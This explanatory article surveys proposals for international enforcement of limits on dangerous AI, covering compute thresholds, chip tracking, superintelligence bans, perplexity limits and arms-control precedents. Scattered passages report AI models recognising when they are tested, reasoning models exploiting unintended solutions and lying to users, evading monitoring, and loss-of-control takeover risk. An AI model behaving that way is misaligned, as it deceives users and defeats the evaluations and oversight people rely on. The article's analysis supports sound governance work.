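# International enforcement of limits on dangerous AI: bans, moratoria, export controls, licensing and registration

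## What is an international enforcement body for AI, and what would it have to do?

An international enforcement body for artificial intelligence (AI) would be an institution founded by states to stop anyone from making, spreading or recklessly using dangerous AI systems. No such body exists, though governments have set up international panels that study AI and forums that discuss it. People who want something stronger mostly look to arms control for a model, above all to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

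The existing bodies work through information and persuasion. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 to give member states a shared base of facts, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Days later, the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for deliberation, in Geneva, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the European Journal of International Law's blog, found very little in the participants' statements about a forum that could keep AI development from threatening peace or security. The G7, the OECD and a series of AI summits also work on shared norms, and the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance*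 (2026) lists them alongside the UN process. None of these can send inspectors into a data centre or forbid a company to train a model.

The UN Security Council can order sanctions, but it has no AI rules to apply. Three heads of AI companies briefed it in September 2026. According to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that same week that AI must stay under human control, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it.

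The most useful map of the proposals is a literature review by Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*. They sorted 49 proposals for new AI bodies by what each body would be for, and arrived at seven purposes: building scientific consensus, building political consensus and norms, coordinating policy, enforcing standards or restrictions, responding to emergencies, doing research jointly, and distributing benefits. That was the state of proposals in 2023, and more detailed drafts have appeared since. Enforcement proposals were already especially common, and the review lists the tools they rely on:

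- Bans and moratoria forbid an activity, either for good or until a date or condition arrives.
- Nonproliferation regimes leave a technology with those who already have it and keep it from everyone else.
- Export-control lists name goods, software and know-how that may leave a country only with a government licence. The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime keep lists of this kind.
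- Monitoring and verification gather the evidence that states are keeping their commitments, as the IAEA's Department of Safeguards does.
- Licensing regimes allow an activity only after an authority has given permission.
- Registers record who holds each unit of a key material or resource. Maas and Villalobos suggest the ship-registration work of the International Maritime Organization as a precedent that few people have explored.

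The review also includes confidence-building measures, such as the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which make states' behaviour easier to interpret without restricting much of it.

The seven categories overlap. The review lists the IAEA as a regulator, an enforcer and, because of its nuclear fuel bank, a distributor of benefits. Trager and others propose an organisation that would certify countries' AI oversight. The review puts this plan under "coordination", although it includes trade barriers against countries that fail, which would ordinarily count as punishment. It is safer to judge a proposal by the powers it grants than by its category.

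The gravest fear behind calls for such powers is loss of control, meaning AI systems that act against people's interests and that people can no longer stop. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that superintelligence (AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks) could permanently disempower humanity and plausibly cause its extinction. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, assuming AI comes to outperform humans at everything. That is expert opinion, and nobody can measure the risk directly. The evidence on misuse is more concrete. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026)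 report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They also report that state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that racing makes all of these dangers worse and warns of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives. Scher and colleagues also worry about AI that undermines deterrence between states and so rewards whoever strikes first.

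The right tool depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. Keeping dangerous models away from terrorists is a nonproliferation problem, and a club of leading AI states could help solve it. But the club would not address the risk of a leading company losing control of its own system unless those states also accepted limits on themselves.

Most proposals would create the body by treaty, a written agreement that binds states under international law. A state becomes a party by formally accepting the treaty's obligations, usually by signing and then ratifying it. A state that is not a party has no obligations under the treaty, however dangerous its conduct. Many treaties also create a secretariat, a permanent staff that organises meetings, collects the parties' reports and helps them carry out the treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention has a small one, the Implementation Support Unit, which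 has no power to punish anyone. The IAEA is a full organisation with its own founding statute, inspectors and a Board of Governors that supervises its work through the year. Some treaties create no institution and leave the parties to monitor each other.

### The three jobs of enforcement

Whichever tools it uses, an enforcement body needs a rule clear enough that everyone can tell when somebody has broken it, a way to detect violations, and a response that leaves the violator worse off than compliance would have. The draft by Scher and colleagues would cap the scale of AI training and limit research. It would detect violations by tracking and inspecting AI chips, and respond with sanctions, visa bans and, if those fail, action to disrupt the offending project.

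Detection and response multiply. Suppose that breaking the rule would bring a state a gain *g*, that the others would catch it with probability *p*, and that their response would cost it *c*. On a simple expected-value reckoning, cheating does not pay so long as

*p* × *c* > *g*

If inspectors catch one breach in four, the penalty must be more than four times the violator's gain to deter a breach. If either the chance of being caught (*p*) or the penalty (*c*) is zero, there is no deterrence, however large the other is.

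With AI, enforcement also has to work before a state builds a superintelligence. Afterwards, it might be impossible to punish the state if it could control the superintelligence, and pointless if it couldn't. Detecting a breach and responding to it therefore has to take less time than the state needs to reach the forbidden result once it stops complying, which is called the breakout time.

The nuclear regime has at different times lacked each of the three. The IAEA already had a safeguards document when China tested its first bomb in 1964, but China broke no treaty it had joined, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) dates only from 1968. Iraq had joined the NPT, but in the 1980s it ran a secret enrichment programme while IAEA inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and the scale of the programme came out only after the 1991 Gulf War. In North Korea, inspectors found in 1992 that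 their measurements did not match the plutonium the government had declared, but no offer or threat from other states kept the country from leaving the treaty in 2003 and testing a bomb in 2006.

States partly repaired this in 1997, when the Additional Protocol strengthened the IAEA's powers of verification, 40 years after the agency's founding. Maas and Villalobos report a worry about using this history as a template for advanced AI, which may not leave an institution decades to acquire its powers one at a time.

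### What an inspector could count

A clear rule has to be about something people can observe. Kaushik and Korda, two critics whom Maas and Villalobos quote, compared indiscriminate regulation of AI to regulating "the concept of nuclear fission itself". This is a fair objection to a vague ban. Nuclear inspectors, however, account for physical materials such as uranium and plutonium, and the closest equivalent in AI is computing hardware.

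An AI model consists mainly of numbers called weights, of which modern systems have hundreds of billions or even trillions. During training, a computer works through enormous amounts of data and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model performs well. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions, and it leaves the weights unchanged. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took, although a popular model may give billions of answers. The finished weights are stored as a file, and anyone who obtains a copy can run the model on suitable hardware without repeating the training. A limit on training therefore cannot recall an open-weight model, which is one whose weights anyone can already download.

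The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, as Our World in Data defines it. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training a model, and the usual way to estimate it from hardware, which Sevilla, Heim and colleagues set out, is

training compute = number of chips × operations per second × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

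Take 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 100 days. The H100's peak speed is 1,979 trillion operations per second when it works with 8-bit numbers, the figure that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses to convert other chips into "H100-equivalents". No large training run reaches the peak, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30% to 50% as typical, so take 40%. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds. Then

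10,000 × (1.979 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

or 68 followed by 24 zeros. The largest training run that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such figures, lists as known is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On the same assumptions that would take some 73,000 H100s for 100 days. A single H100 would need about 20,000 years. This is why frontier models, those at or near the highest capability so far, require thousands of chips at once, and why the chips have to be specialised ones: an ordinary processor does far fewer of these operations per second.

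The formula's result is only as accurate as its inputs, which an outsider often has to guess. The same H100 runs at about half the speed with 16-bit numbers, which would halve the total above. Epoch AI treats its best-documented estimates as accurate to within a factor of three in either direction, and its speculative ones, including GPT-4's, only to within a factor of about 31. Speculative estimates could prove only gross violations of a treaty. Inspectors with access to a developer's records could make far more accurate estimates because they would know the inputs. They could also check the result by a separate method. For the most common kind of language model, that method multiplies the number of weights by the amount of training data, the number of passes through the data, and six.

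Even an exact figure for training compute is an imperfect guide to danger. Scher and colleagues concede that better algorithms and data mean the same amount of training compute produces a more capable model each year. Bengio and colleagues add that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Computing capacity is also growing quickly. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that, by December 2025, one Microsoft site could complete 23 runs of that size every month.

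A count of chips also does not show what they are being used for. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and it split its computing that year roughly evenly between inference and research and development. An inspector who found a hall full of AI chips would still have to determine which of the two they were being used for.

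### Who makes the chips

Counting chips would be hopeless if many countries could make them. At present very few can, and no country does it alone.

| Stage | Main firms | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | United States |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Samsung | Taiwan, South Korea |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
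| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |

Lithography machines print circuits onto silicon with light. According to the think tank MacroPolo, only ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet machines needed for the most advanced chips, and each one costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build. TSMC uses these machines to make roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips. The processor then needs stacks of very fast memory beside it, which are joined to it in a step called packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes memory and packaging as recent bottlenecks in the supply of AI chips. According to Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, the United States and its friends also control many lesser-known inputs.

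Inspectors could count AI chips more easily at the packaging stage of this chain than at the fabrication plant. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four American designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory by value, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. The rest of that production goes into phones, personal computers and other goods, so an inspector counting wafers as they left the fabrication plant would have to separate the AI chips from many others.

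This concentration may not last. China has its own manufacturer, SMIC, which according to MacroPolo was making an older and less capable generation of chips, and the Chinese government has strong reasons to close the gap. Scher and colleagues cite the spread of hardware and the loosening of supply bottlenecks among their reasons not to delay an agreement. Monitoring factories also covers only new chips. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of existing capacity at the end of 2025. Everyone else held the rest, including any governments that would prefer not to declare their chips.

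## What would a ban or moratorium on dangerous AI prohibit?

A ban on dangerous AI could outlaw superintelligence itself, or it could limit the computation used to train a model or the abilities a model may have. It could also let development continue until an agreed sign of danger triggers a pause. Most of these proposals are moratoria that would end once somebody shows that the danger has passed. They differ greatly in how easily an inspector could tell that a company had broken the rule.

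### Superintelligence by name

In October 2025, tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and ordinary citizens signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The statement, as quoted by Scher and colleagues, says the ban should last until most scientists agree that superintelligence will be developed safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports developing it. Developing AI short of superintelligence would stay legal.

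Some legislators have since taken up the idea, and Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on bills in the United States and the United Kingdom. More than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, but the government replied that this was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Andrea Miotti, of the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act at once rather than wait for another warning shot.

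A ban that names superintelligence is easy to explain but hard to apply, because nobody can tell beforehand which training run would produce one, and a company could do so without intending to. If superintelligence is defined as AI that beats humans at every cognitive task, a developer could defend a system that does so at everything except one obscure skill. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, closes this loophole by defining superintelligence as any AI so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. However, inspectors could not safely test whether a system meets that definition.

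The same draft avoids this problem by having the other parties presume that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and beyond the treaty's limits is aiming for superintelligence. Nobody then has to prove what the developer intended, but the ban's effectiveness depends on how well the limits are chosen.

### Large training runs

The most detailed set of limits is in the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Like the annotated version on the book's website, which differs mainly in who would govern the treaty, it relies on training compute:

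| Training | Status under the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | Legal without permission |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Legal with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Illegal |

Post-training is training done after a model's main training, for example to make it better at mathematics or at following instructions. In the annotated version, post-training also includes any new training of a model that predates the treaty. Without this rule, a company could keep improving a powerful model trained before the ban.

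According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, the developer of a run in the middle band would have to report its code, data and estimated FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run, and the treaty's technical staff could pause it if an intermediate result alarmed them. The staff could also authorise some specialised runs, such as those for narrow medical or safety purposes. People could keep using existing models, and work on self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and industrial automation could continue.

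The upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is low by industry standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Both are open-weight models that had already exceeded the limit when the draft came out. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit. The draft would therefore prohibit training runs of a size that companies had already completed, as well as larger ones. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and they think a limit set too high would do far more harm than one set too low.

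Other people have made very different guesses about where to set the threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares the levels at which various proposals would begin to regulate training. Miotti and Wasil chose 10²¹ FLOP in an earlier draft treaty, Bilge chose 10²³, Trager and others 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵. The highest is ten thousand times the lowest. Some of the plans have a second tier, in which only a joint international laboratory may train larger models. Bilge would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for such a laboratory and cap its training runs at 2.5 × 10²⁵. Domestic rules have used higher thresholds for milder purposes. The European Union's AI Act classes models above 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required companies to report on models above 10²⁶.

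Scher and colleagues leave open what would end the ban. They suggest waiting until the field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) has been solving problems for years. They would also want experts to agree that its methods work on superintelligence, and they would want strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build the superintelligence. All this might take decades. One objection is that AI could do the alignment research itself, so a short pause would be enough. They reply that AI systems able to solve the problem quickly might already be too dangerous to trust, while weaker ones might not solve it. This casts doubt on a short pause but doesn't prove that decades are necessary, and they accept that even five years might reduce the risk substantially.

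Lifting the ban would presumably need the consent of both the United States and China, because the draft requires its governing council to approve any fundamental change unanimously. A state could leave with 12 months' notice, but the others could use that time to ensure it did not keep the means to build a superintelligence.

### What sixteen chips can do

A limit on FLOP would have little effect if anyone could train in secret, so the draft also limits hardware. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored sites, and the treaty's staff would track AI chips from the factory onwards. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, so the rule would affect almost no private owners of computers.

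The annotated version puts the speed of an H100 at 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, or about 10¹⁵. At 40% of peak speed, sixteen of them perform

16 × (0.99 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

They would reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days and 10²⁴ in about five years. Switching to 8-bit numbers would halve these times but would not increase the amount of training allowed, because the annotated draft counts every operation equally, whatever number format the developer uses.

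The annotations defend the limit on chips by arguing that it would make a large illegal run infeasibly slow. This is true for the upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but the owner of a legal, unmonitored cluster could pass the 10²² threshold in under three weeks and the 10²³ limit on post-training in six months. For runs below 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft depends much more on people obeying it or on others reporting those who don't.

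An obvious way to cheat would be to buy many small clusters and connect them. If a hundred clusters of this size could share the work perfectly, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days. The annotated draft therefore treats chips as a single cluster if they are in the same place, work on a task together, or have connections faster than 25 gigabits per second, which is more than internet connections outside data centres provide. Training over slow connections is difficult now, but research could make it easier, which is one reason the draft also restricts research.

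### Why the draft restricts research

A bigger reason is that training keeps becoming more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If a capability takes *C* FLOP now, it will take *C* / 3ᵗ after *t* years. The requirement has fallen a hundredfold when

3ᵗ = 100, so *t* = ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years

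Work that takes 10²⁴ FLOP now would then take 10²², and sixteen chips could do it in 18 days without anyone's permission. This hundredfold drop would take about six and a half years if the requirement fell twofold a year, and a little under three years if it fell fivefold.

The treaty's staff could lower the limits each year to keep up. Under MIRI's summary, they could update thresholds subject to a veto by the council, and their director could make emergency changes lasting up to 30 days. But to keep restricting capability as tightly, they would also have to cut the number of chips that people may own unmonitored threefold a year, from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year and less than one after three. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs. On these figures, the limit would fall to the capacity of a home computer in roughly three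 and a half to five years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A jump might leave the parties very little time to respond, unlike a steady decline in the computation needed. A future method might not need large numbers of specialised chips, which would make counting chips useless.

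The draft restricts research on training methods that would greatly increase the capabilities of general-purpose models or greatly reduce the computation they need. It also restricts research on training spread across many sites, on more efficient AI chips, and on ways of making those chips. The treaty's staff would review or forbid the work, depending on the topic. Developers of permitted medium-sized models might have to choose from a list of approved methods, so that an unfamiliar technique would itself be evidence of a breach.

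Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They defend it here because AI improves through both computing power and better algorithms, so if a treaty limits only one, progress will continue through the other. Restricting research seems hard to avoid in a ban meant to last decades. The argument is less convincing for a moratorium of a year or two, because a lower FLOP limit could offset a threefold or even ninefold gain in efficiency over that period.

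The rule would also be difficult to obey in good faith. Researchers often don't know how much a new method will help until they have tried it, and by then they may have broken the law. Governments could also abuse the power to watch researchers and monitor their computers. Scher and colleagues answer that the current race is worse, because it could leave control of a superintelligence with perhaps one to ten people. Readers who doubt that superintelligence is near will not think the risk of abuse is worth taking. Finally, the draft depends on only thousands or tens of thousands of people having the skills to do the forbidden research. That would no longer hold if AI systems could do AI research, which Scher and colleagues give as a reason to stop before anyone has built such systems.

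### Measured capability

A treaty could forbid dangerous abilities directly, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, rather than use training compute as a stand-in for danger. Models of any size would be legal if they passed tests for these abilities, so the treaty would permit large harmless models but prohibit small dangerous ones that a FLOP limit would miss. A ban on a particular model would end when its developer had removed the ability or made it safe.

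The tests are not yet good enough for this purpose. Scholefield and colleagues point out that small changes in a question's wording can change a model's score considerably, and that nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has warned that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Even a clear result can be hard to interpret, because a model that answers biology questions well may still be no help to someone trying to make a weapon. The researcher Righetti therefore wants tests that would settle the matter for policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether novices could make a weapon with the model's help.

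What a ban prohibits depends heavily on whether regulators must show that a model is dangerous, as Righetti assumes, or developers must supply positive evidence that it is safe, as Miotti and Wasil propose. In *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, Bilge (2026) recounts that in August 2026 OpenAI announced it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its own safety framework, in one of its models. That announcement would be enough to stop the model only if developers had to prove safety. The same model could therefore be banned under one treaty and allowed under another, even if both listed the same forbidden abilities. Bilge adds that the *Financial Times* reported the following week that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for these assessments, which is a good reason not to leave the tests to the companies.

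Testing also finds a dangerous ability only after the model exists, when someone could already steal or misuse it. Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors would then have to control inference as well as training, which would be more invasive. This is their main reply to people who would rather pause later.

### A pause with a trigger

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025, combines a compute limit with tests. Developers could legally exceed the limit, but they would then have to let government AI safety institutes examine the model at intervals during its development, with access to some or all of its inner workings. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk of misuse or loss of control, the state would have to make sure the developer paused work on the model.

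Smaller models would be unaffected, and so would larger ones that satisfied the institutes. The pause would apply to one model at a time and would naturally end when the institutes were convinced that the model's risk was acceptable. Outside auditors would also check each developer's security and management. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian AI, and unlike several rival plans, it would not exempt an international laboratory.

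Governments may find this much easier to accept than MIRI's draft, since it forbids nothing until there is evidence of danger. But the proposal leaves the most contentious decisions to the institutes, which would choose the compute limit and judge what risk is acceptable. It also has all the weaknesses of the tests. Examining models during training helps to avoid finding dangerous abilities too late, provided that they appear gradually enough for the institutes to notice them between examinations. Scher and colleagues think nobody can count on this, because there is no reliable way to predict when such abilities will appear.

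### The argument over perplexity

In late November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies agree on common limits based instead on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen in training. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ be the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. Then

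loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time. Its loss, which is the logarithm of the perplexity, would be 0.69. Lower is better. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that OpenAI reports the loss in practice.

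On a set of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Pachocki also expects models to become better at recognising when someone is testing them, which would make capability tests less trustworthy.

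A limit on perplexity has one clear advantage over a limit on FLOP, which is that it would not need tightening every year as pretraining (the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) becomes more efficient. Better algorithms lower perplexity just as more computation does. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes someone at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as saying that perplexity is much better than compute alone because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

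On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, endorsed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and companies would have to prove they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman also think it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so nothing would be prohibited until companies reached the first threshold. They did not specify where that threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that cheated, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of having no limits. That is a little harsh,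 since a threshold that companies may not pass without safeguards is a real limit once someone specifies it, though there is nothing to enforce until then.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's openness, published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool. The trouble is that it takes no account of reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good results, such as correct solutions to problems. Some of Kaplan's figures, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists them, show how much this matters:

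| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Caputo (2025) had made a similar objection to compute rules almost two years earlier in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, when companies were turning to models that reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models and reinforcement learning took off.

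Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can shift the number by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. The third is that companies barred from lowering their loss any further will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path", according to the reply quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Scher and colleagues give this worry some support in their draft, where they observe that reasoning models are especially prone to exploit unintended solutions and to lie to their users. But the draft also has a separate limit on post-training, which covers reinforcement learning.

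One estimate suggests that a limit on perplexity could slow AI progress but would not, by itself, amount to a ban. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that capability rose about half as fast among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity before post-training as at the open-weight frontier as a whole (52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it is, particularly if a limit pushed all of a company's effort into post-training.

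Such a limit would also be awkward to enforce across companies. Each company tests its models on its own private code, so Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare how fast the losses fall but not the losses themselves. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models break text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token and would make them look closer to any fixed limit. Dividing the loss by the number of characters would mostly correct for that. The companies would still need a common test text that none of them had trained on, and someone independent to keep it secret and run the test. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan would also have outside evaluators work inside the companies.

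## What do past bans and moratoria show?

Nobody has tried an international ban on AI development, so the best evidence on whether one would hold comes from bans and moratoria that governments and scientists have agreed to in other fields. The record is mixed. The Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history after signing a treaty against it, but Russia and the United States have both destroyed all the chemical weapons they declared.

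### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its parties may not develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The United States had already renounced its own programme in 1969, so among the great powers, the Soviet Union had to change the most to comply. The treaty does not provide for inspectors. A state that suspects another of a violation may complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

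Within about two years of signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that developed biological weapons. Ken Alibek, once its deputy head, said it employed about 30,000 people at its peak. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign governments could not prove otherwise. The programme's scale became clear only after scientists began to defect in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Alibek also wrote that Soviet scientists had never believed the United States had ended its own programme. The convention did not provide for inspections, so the United States had no good way to convince them that it was complying.

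Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. Verification stayed off the agenda until 2022, when the parties created a working group to strengthen the treaty. By late August 2026 the group had agreed or nearly agreed 93.5% of its draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). However, the passages on verification mostly settle which topics future talks might cover. The group's final session runs from 7 to 11 December, and an Italian ambassador who helped to create the group warned that the whole process "risks imploding" without a deal.

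The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a far better record. It bans chemicals by purpose, so a party may use chlorine to purify water but not to gas people. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless the owner holds it for a permitted purpose and in a quantity suited to that purpose. The ban therefore covers new poisons automatically. Companies could keep making their ordinary products, which helps explain why the American chemical industry supported the treaty.

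Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons watch the destruction of declared weapons, visit civilian chemical plants and can carry out short-notice challenge inspections. Eight states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it Russian or American. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017. The United States finished on 7 July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline, mainly because destroying nerve gas safely near towns was slow and expensive. The inspectors could confirm only that states had destroyed what they declared. Syria did not declare all of its weapons, and Britain accused Russia of using an undeclared nerve agent, Novichok, in Salisbury in 2018.

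### Nuclear tests

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. No treaty bound them to the pause, so each could resume testing at any time. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff and Defense Department wanted to resume because they thought the pause was holding back weapons development, according to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. France, which had made no commitment to stop testing, exploded its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, abandoned the pause on 31 August 1961, and the Soviet Union resumed testing the next day, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. The new Soviet tests included the largest nuclear explosion ever, at about 50 megatons.

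In *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, a collection of American diplomatic records, an official named Scoville estimates that the Soviets had probably been arranging the logistics for new nuclear tests since the spring and had obviously worked hard on new designs since 1958. The pause had stopped the explosions but not the preparations for them. Participants in the same discussion worried that a formal treaty would not stop such preparations either.

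In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled for a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other states could detect them fairly easily. They went on testing underground, and the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, argues that the treaty helped the arms race by making these tests routine. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) lists 2,048 tests up to 1996, about 1,500 of them underground. Some of the underground tests technically broke the 1963 treaty by venting radioactive dust that drifted abroad. According to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013), the two superpowers had a "gentlemen's agreement" to keep quiet about each other's possible breaches.

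The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. It has 188 signatories and, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), 179 ratifications. It is not in force because it lacks ratification from nine of the 44 states that must ratify it. Good Morning America lists them as the United States, China, Iran, Egypt, Israel, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. Even so, only three countries, none of them signatories, have openly tested since 1996. India and Pakistan did so in 1998, and North Korea did so between 2006 and 2017.

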